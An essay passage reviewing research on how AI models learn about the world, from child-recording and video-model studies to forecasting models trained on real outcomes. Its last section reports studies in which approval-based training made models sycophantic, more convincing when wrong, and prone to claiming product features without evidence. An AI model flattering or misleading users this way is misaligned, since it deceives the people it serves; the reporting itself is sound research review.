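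The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four frames from the child's recordings. It picked the right frame 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With photographs from other sources, it was right 35 per cent of the time. So a fairly general method can learn some links between words and objects from part of one child's experience, though it has trouble with unfamiliar examples. The network also had an advantage over a child because people had already transcribed the speech into separate words. Although it learned passively, it benefited from the child's choices about where to look.

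A text-trained model can't do this task because it has no way to receive the pictures, so the result doesn't show whether seeing a ball improves what a model knows about balls from language. Wentao Wang and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this. They used recordings from one child to train some networks on language alone and others on language and images. Even without images, the networks learned to separate nouns from verbs and animals from clothes. Images made the networks slightly better at predicting words in context, especially nouns and verbs, but didn't fundamentally change how they represented language.

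### Visual knowledge before any images

Language models trained on large amounts of text already contain a lot of information useful for visual tasks. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Junlin Han and colleagues ran more than 100 controlled experiments. They varied the text used to train a language model, then connected the model to an image-processing network and tested it on visual tasks.

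They found that the ability to reason about an image came largely from text that contains a lot of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, and kept improving as the share of such text grew. The ability to perceive what is in the image depended more on the image network and on later training with pictures. Descriptions of the visual world were important, but adding more than a small amount made little difference.

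This makes it harder to attribute all of a combined model's successes to images. A model that correctly predicts which of two pictured containers will overflow may have learned the reasoning from text and needed the picture only to find out how full they are. V-JEPA 2 splits the work in the same way. Its encoder represents video but does not produce words, so Assran and colleagues had to connect it to a language model before it could answer questions about videos. The combined system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about video, among the best results for a model of its size.

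### Exploring without language

In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, Fang (2026) makes a stronger claim for physical experience. Fang placed a simulated agent in an empty room on a grid. The agent could see a seven-by-seven square of cells and chose its actions at random. A small network turned each view into a summary of 32 numbers and learned to predict the next summary from the current one and the action.

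Fang examined the summaries in three ways. A linear probe was right 64.7 per cent of the time about which of four directions the agent was facing. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, but a probe on an untrained network was right 54.7 per cent, so training the network added ten percentage points.

The next test was whether places close together in the room had similar summaries. Fang took 500 moments and compared every pair. The similarity of two positions was

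similarity = 1 / (1 + |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|)

so two positions that are two cells apart in one direction and one in the other have a similarity of 1/4. The correlation with the similarity of the summaries was 0.144, compared with 0.029 for an untrained network. This is a clear increase, but the match is still weak.

In the last test, which Fang calls a double knockout, a stronger penalty made all the summaries identical, and the probe's score fell to 26.8 per cent. Fang argues that prediction and knowledge of space failed together because both depended on the geometry of the room. But identical summaries contain no information, so every ability that depends on them would fail. Fang acknowledges this, and also that the link between better prediction and better knowledge of direction was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the amount of training.

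That link has another problem. The paper's loss function rewards predictable summaries but doesn't require them to preserve the picture, so it risks the collapse that V-JEPA's second encoder is meant to prevent. Even in the successful version, the average distance between summaries shrank from 0.029 to 0.002 during training. Shrinking the summaries and predictions by that factor would by itself reduce the squared error about 210-fold, without any improvement in prediction.

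Fang also claims that language models have a structural disadvantage that no increase in size can overcome, because the text they predict carries no physical geometry. The study didn't test a language model, and the claim conflicts with the results on place names in Llama 2 and on the Othello networks. Fang also didn't train a second network on the same views without the actions, so the results can't show that acting taught the network more than watching would have.

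The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that a network can learn something about space without words. It also shows how much this learning depends on what the agent experiences. In a version with four rooms, the agent moved at random and rarely passed through the narrow doorways, so it spent less than 3 per cent of its time outside the first room. The probe never identified the agent's direction more than 30 per cent of the time.

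### Which facts video supplies

*Embodied AI*, a survey by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), says that language models with vision reason well about tasks but overlook physical constraints, while world models simulate physics well but lack high-level meaning. The tests of V-JEPA and the video generators suggest that world models simulate physics less well than the survey says. These systems are best at learning how objects look from moment to moment, how they usually move, and that they tend to persist and keep their shape. They are much less reliable about how objects affect one another, and they don't seem to learn general laws that they can apply to unfamiliar cases.

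Images also let a system recognise a particular object and determine its current state. A text-trained model may have learned that glass breaks and that a full cup spills, but it needs a camera or a description to determine that a particular cup is glass and full. To learn about names, dates, promises and laws, a video model needs language, or at least footage of written or spoken words. A silent film of a wedding, for example, shows two people exchanging rings but not whether the marriage is legal.

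The way researchers train these models prevents them from learning some facts that a camera could record. A camera left beside the lake for a century would show how often it froze in December, without depending on the writers who exaggerate the ice. But V-JEPA learns from clips about three seconds long. It could learn what ice looks like and how snow blows across it, but its loss would not reward it for comparing one December with the next. The model would therefore never learn from the film how many winters the lake froze, a fact that the weather log gives in a single line.

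## Models trained on real outcomes and on the results of their own actions

The number of winters in which a lake froze would be very useful to a system that had to forecast the ice every December and lost points for errors. Since 2025 several groups have trained language models in a similar way, on questions about politics, prices and sport. Their experiments bear directly on Sutton's complaint, because the models first learn to predict text and then receive rewards that depend on what actually happened.

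### Hiding the future from a model

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, as follows:

1. A program collects news articles published before a chosen date.
2. It uses them to write a yes-or-no question that later events will settle.
3. The model reads the articles and the question, reasons in writing and ends with a probability. It does this four times.
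4. A separate language model reads later news and decides whether the event happened.
5. A scoring rule turns each probability into a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat reasoning that scored above the average of the four.

The researchers choose events that have already happened, but too recently for the model to have learned about them from its original text, so nobody has to wait for the outcomes.

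*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, used the Brier score as a penalty. Suppose the event happens and the four forecasts were 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The penalties are 0.01, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.49. Training encourages the reasoning behind the first two forecasts, whose penalties are below the average of 0.21, and discourages the reasoning behind the other two. This may be a mistake, because if the event really had a 20 per cent chance, 0.3 was the best forecast and the others scored better by luck.

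Over many events the luck evens out. If events of some kind happen with frequency q and a forecaster always says p, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when p equals q. For a lake that freezes in 20 Decembers out of 100, always forecasting 0.2 gives an average penalty of 0.16, forecasting 0 gives 0.20, and repeating the mistaken writers' 0.8 gives 0.52. Some other reasonable-looking scores favor a wrong forecast. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and result, forecasting 0.2 would give an average penalty of 0.32 and forecasting 0 would give only 0.20, so the forecaster would do best to claim that the lake never freezes.

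Even with a good score, a detail of the training method can push a model's forecasts to extremes. The standard version of the method divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of the rewards in the group. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model this way in 2025, 39.3 per cent of its forecasts were below 10 or above 90 per cent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one answer, the model accepted that Ukraine would come up at Donald Trump's press conference with Emmanuel Macron, but gave a probability of zero to Trump saying "Ukraine" 20 or more times. Without the division, 7.9 per cent of forecasts were that extreme, although some answers switched between English and Chinese.

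*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) explains why. Suppose several forecasts that the lake will freeze are close to 0.2. Their Brier scores differ about four times as much if it freezes as if it doesn't, so dividing by the spread of the scores shrinks the training update after a freeze about four times as much. By the formula derived in the paper, training then behaves as if the lake froze about 6 per cent of the time. The imbalance grows as the forecasts fall, and they drift towards zero.

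### Three sets of results

In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet money on events, and on 100,000 more that software had generated. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven of the model's forecasts was slightly better than a forecast from OpenAI's much larger o1, but clearly worse than Polymarket's own prices.

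The 2026 model improved more. On 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting site, its Brier score fell by 27 per cent. Its calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities it stated and how often those events happened, fell from 0.22 to 0.10. The fall in Brier score looks more impressive than it is because the untrained model scored 0.247, little better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50 per cent to every question. The 2026 paper's four authors all work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells the method, as do three of the 2025 paper's five authors.

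Yes-or-no questions are a crude test, since a model with bad reasons is still right half the time on an evenly balanced set. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn news articles into about 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model being trained gives one answer and its confidence c. It scores 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. If its confidence matches its chance of being right, its average score is c². For a 5 per cent guess that is only 0.0025, so the model gains little by looking for a guess. Trained on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a bonus for right answers. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still scores best by reporting its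 true confidence. "Unknown" fell to about 4 per cent of answers. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score on their test than OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search a dated news archive for itself, whereas in most of this work the researchers supply the articles. They also trained it to forecast each event on several dates before the event was settled. Their questions often have many possible answers, so they use a Brier score that adds the squared errors for all the answers and can reach 2.

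| Study and test | Before training | After training | Equal probability for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025: Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.25 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026: Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.25 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026: their own questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.25 |
| Ye and colleagues: Forecast-Dojo | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 |
| Ye and colleagues: FutureX | 0.612 | 0.528 | 0.680 |

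Lower scores are better, and the last two rows aren't comparable with the others.

### Better knowledge or better calibration

A forecaster can improve its score without getting better at telling which events will happen. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of a hundred events, and 70 of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.25. If it learns to assign 0.7 to all of them instead, its score improves to 0.21.

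Some of the gain in the 2026 paper by Turtel and colleagues must come from better calibration. If the calibration errors were about equally large at every level of confidence, correcting them would account for roughly half of the improvement on Metaculus. Chandak and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised accuracy only from 19.3 to 22.4 per cent, while the confidence score, on which higher is better, rose from −0.009 to 0.086. Before training, the model was so overconfident that it would have scored better by assigning zero confidence to every answer.

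Ye and colleagues separated the sources of their gain more carefully. They saved the articles that the model found before and after training, and had different models forecast from each set without searching. The articles found after training improved the score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from better use of the evidence. This improvement includes more than calibration, because the share of questions on which the answer the model rated most likely was correct also rose, from 41.6 to 50.5 per cent, and adjusting a model's confidence doesn't change which answer it rates most likely.

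With no articles to read, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than giving every answer an equal probability, and the trained model scored 0.765, almost the same as equal probabilities. So there is little sign that training on outcomes gave the model facts that would help it forecast new events. It mainly taught the model to judge evidence and to make less confident forecasts when it had none. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, from the forecasting company Mantic, reports a result that fits this. Outcome training raised a model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight, but the gain was only about three points when the model had no research to read and no tools for building a forecast.

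Training can also change how a model looks for evidence, but the effect differs between studies. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues found that searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question as calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 24.0 to 47.0 while it gathered evidence more broadly.

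There has been much less research on whether any of this carries over to ordinary factual questions. Turtel and Ye tested their models only on forecasting. Chandak and colleagues also tried three general tests without supplying any articles: SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and two sets of difficult academic questions. Calibration improved on all three, though this does not mean the models knew more. With better calibration, a user could have the model reply "I don't know" whenever its confidence is low, which would address the invented birthdays that Kalai and colleagues predicted.

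The forecasts also became somewhat more consistent with one another. Chandak and colleagues checked, for example, that an event was never given a higher probability than something it implied. Violations fell by 15 per cent on one measure and 4 per cent on another in their detailed results, although their main text gives 44 and 19 per cent. However, the probabilities for an event and its opposite, which should add up to one, were further from that total after training than before. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether the model treats its forecasts as facts about the world. If it did, it should rely on the same forecast across different questions, including questions about the opposite event.

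### Ways for the future to leak in

If a model has already read about an event, asking it to forecast that event only tests its memory. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this and related mistakes undermined several early claims that language models could match the best human forecasters. In some studies the models could remember the outcome, and in others a web search returned articles from after the event.

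Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of the news instead of web searches, because publishers edit old articles and search engines rank pages using later information. They gave the model nothing from the last month before each outcome. A worse problem was that more than 40 per cent of the questions that had passed earlier checks contained the answer. A model trained on the raw questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for answers in the questions.

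The other studies are less secure against leaked answers. The test questions in Turtel and colleagues' 2026 study begin in February 2025, but Qwen3's developers released the model in April 2025 and have not said when its training text ends. Any leak would probably have helped the model before it was trained on outcomes too, so it can't easily explain the whole gain. Mantic tested its model on questions from the second quarter of 2025 after training it on others that ran to December 2025. A training question about the autumn, with research attached, could reveal what had happened in the spring. Ye and colleagues used a safer method. They included only events from after their model's release, and all the test events came later than the training ones.

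Training on questions about events that haven't happened yet is safer still. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks a model 500 questions every evening, such as whether Dallas will reach a certain temperature, and looks up the answers the next evening. It discards the questions it can't settle, about 36 per cent in one five-day period, and updates the model on the rest. Three small models generally improved over eight days. But the models could search the web freely, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that they could find prediction markets there. A model that learns that bettors are usually right can forecast well by copying the odds from Polymarket.

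### Outcomes that arrive as text

Even without betting odds, the outcomes used to train these models usually come from people's writing. Chandak and colleagues took their answers from news articles, and Turtel and colleagues (2026) used a language model to determine outcomes from the news. If every newspaper misreported an election, the training would reward the model for predicting the wrong result. The temperatures and commodity prices in FutureWorld are closer to direct measurements, though they also depend on people publishing them.

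This target still differs from that of ordinary text prediction. Outcome training rewards a model for matching January's report on the lake, and what writers said in November is useful only to the extent that it helps the model do that. Waiting for outcomes replaces some of the labelling of verified claims that Bengio wants engineers to do. But it works only for claims that a later event settles, and no event next month will confirm or refute most historical claims or many scientific ones.

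A forecaster also still only observes events, because its forecast of the ice doesn't affect the ice. The only actions that matter in these experiments are searches. Han and colleagues reward the model for searches that lead to good forecasts, but don't train it to produce the text that the searches return. This separates the model's actions from its observations, as Ortega and colleagues advised, but it also gives the model no practice at predicting the results of its own actions.

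### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

Sutton wants systems to learn mainly from such results. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay, he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argue that AI has nearly used up the best human text in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, and that imitating people can't take a system beyond what people know. They propose that agents learn over years, whereas current systems mostly handle short, separate conversations. Agents would also act on the world and observe it through sensors and software as well as by talking to people. Their rewards would come from measured consequences, and they would be free to reason in ways that people don't.

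"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of a health assistant whose reward is based on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. A human judge who rates advice before anyone has tried it can only reward advice the judge already thinks is good, but if strange advice works, the measurements will show it. The paper also argues that a system trained to imitate human thought a thousand years ago might have explained the world through religion, and one trained three hundred years ago through Newton's mechanics. To go further, either system would have had to make predictions, carry out experiments and find its principles wrong.

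The historical argument is persuasive about new discoveries but less so about what is already known, because a model trained today learns physics from people who did carry out the experiments. The essay's best example of learning by experience, the mathematics system AlphaProof, also started from about 100,000 human proofs. It then generated about 100 million of its own, and a program checked each one. That fits Patel's view that imitation is a good starting point for learning from reward. Real-world measurements are also easier to fool than a proof checker, which is never wrong about a proof. A step counter, for example, counts steps when somebody shakes it. Silver and Sutton would address this by letting the user's feedback adjust which measurements count, which brings human approval back in at a higher level.

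### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A passive learner might at least learn how to find things out. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with a simulated agent and a few variables with hidden causal links. In each episode an expert first changed the variables one at a time to see their effects, then used the results to reach a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible. The agent learned only by imitating records of these episodes. The researchers chose two variables and left out of the records every system in which the first influenced the second.

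The agent then acted for itself in systems with exactly that link. It experimented, discovered the link and used it, and its choices were much closer to the best possible ones than to those of simpler strategies such as following correlations. The answer was never in its training data, so the agent could not have memorised it and had instead learned a method for finding it.

In a harder version, the agent had to find the odd one out among objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The researchers deliberately made the training examples ambiguous, with the right object unusual in several ways. Some agents also learned to predict a written explanation that named the property that mattered. These agents then used that property when the researchers separated it from the others. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could also apply a strategy of experimenting to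 new cases when its prompt included a few worked examples with explanations.

So passive training can produce a system that knows how to intervene. This is a problem for the view that only an active learner can learn more than correlations, and a stronger objection than the fact that text contains the results of other people's trials. But the agent still had to act when it met a new system, much as Held and Hein's kittens had to move about for a while before they could use what they saw. The records also came from an expert who experimented perfectly and wrote down everything, whereas most human text reports conclusions and leaves out the failed attempts.

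### Predicting the results of one's own actions

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), Kai Zhang and colleagues let language models act and see the results, practice that the forecasting agents lacked. Companies usually train such agents to imitate records of an expert (a person or a stronger model) doing a task, so the agent never sees what other actions would have done. Zhang and colleagues went back to each recorded situation, had the model suggest other actions, carried them out and saved the results. They used the results in two ways, neither of which needs a reward. In the first, they trained the model to predict what follows each action before it learned to imitate the expert. In the second, they had the model explain, from the results, why the expert's action was better than its own, and trained it on the explanation.

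These methods raised success rates by an average of 9.6 percentage points over imitation alone across eight environments, including simulated housework, travel planning and web browsing. In settings unlike those used in training, the average gain was 9.4 points. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time after imitation alone and 60.2 per cent when it had also learned to predict the results of its actions.

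The results of the actions were text, such as the contents of the web page that appeared after a click, so the first method is next-token prediction with the same loss as ordinary language training. The difference is that the shop's software produced the tokens in response to the model's actions, whereas people write ordinary text. This is good evidence that the source of a target matters separately from its format, and the source was the hardest part of Sutton's complaint to answer. It doesn't show that the same would happen outside software, where an agent can't return to an earlier moment and try something else.

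### The same model taught in two ways

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues compared imitation with reward by training the same 11-billion-parameter model each way. In one task, the model followed directions through city streets described in text. It had to give its moves as compass directions during training, but as "left" or "right" in the test. Before the extra training, it followed the new rule correctly on 80.8 per cent of steps. Further training by reward raised this to 91.8 per cent, while training by imitation cut it to 1.3 per cent.

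The collapse may have a simpler cause than a failure to understand space. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues traced much of this kind of failure to instructions that never varied during training, so the model learned to ignore them. On similar tasks, imitation did far better when the training examples included varied instructions and worked-out reasoning. Chu and colleagues also needed some imitation before their reward training would work, because the original model couldn't keep to the required format.

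Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to make forecasts in two stages. They first trained it to imitate 10,000 examples of reasoning from a stronger model, Grok-3-Mini, and then trained it on outcomes. The second stage made the model more accurate, and its stated probabilities then almost exactly matched how often it was right.

In 2026, Ye and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of passive against active research. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air with Chandak's method, which supplies a fixed set of articles with each question, and another with their own method, which has the model search for itself. When both had to search, the first copy was right 42.8 per cent of the time and the second 50.5 per cent. The copy trained on fixed articles also made fewer tool calls per forecast than the untrained model, 8.3 against 12.4, as one might expect if its training never depended on searching.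 But the two copies also learned from different questions and gave their answers in different forms, so the 7.7-point gap can't all be attributed to searching.

### When the reward is approval

Training a model on the results of its actions can also teach it to say false things, if the training rewards answers that people like. Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief, and 60 per cent of judges prefer a reply that agrees while 40 per cent prefer one that corrects it. A text predictor trained on the judges' own replies would agree about 60 per cent of the time. A model trained to win the judges' approval scores best by agreeing every time, so it can repeat the error more often than the judges do, unless something else in the training discourages this.

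In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that agreement with the user's views was one of the features that best predicted which of two answers people preferred. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was excessively flattering. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery.

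Judges who want the truth but can't recognise it can have the same effect. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human-style feedback about long reading passages and programming problems, and gave people a few minutes to check each answer. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it made their answers more convincing. After the training, people accepted incorrect answers 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programs.

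*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, used a simulated shopping assistant to test whether such a model loses track of the truth or stops reporting it. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product did about a fifth of the time before training on human-style approval and more than four-fifths of the time afterwards. The researchers also asked the model separately what it took to be true, and concluded that the training had mostly made it indifferent to the truth in what it told customers. The model seems to have kept the facts, whereas training on Slocum's planted claims changed what a model relied on.

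Liang and colleagues had tried a remedy earlier that year. They asked customers to rate the advice after they had bought the product and found out whether it worked, so the rating reflected the actual result. Ordinary feedback had raised customers' satisfaction with the advice but led to worse purchases, while delayed feedback improved both. The shop and its products were simulated, so the experiment shows that the timing of a reward can matter, but not how well the method would work for advice whose results take years to appear.
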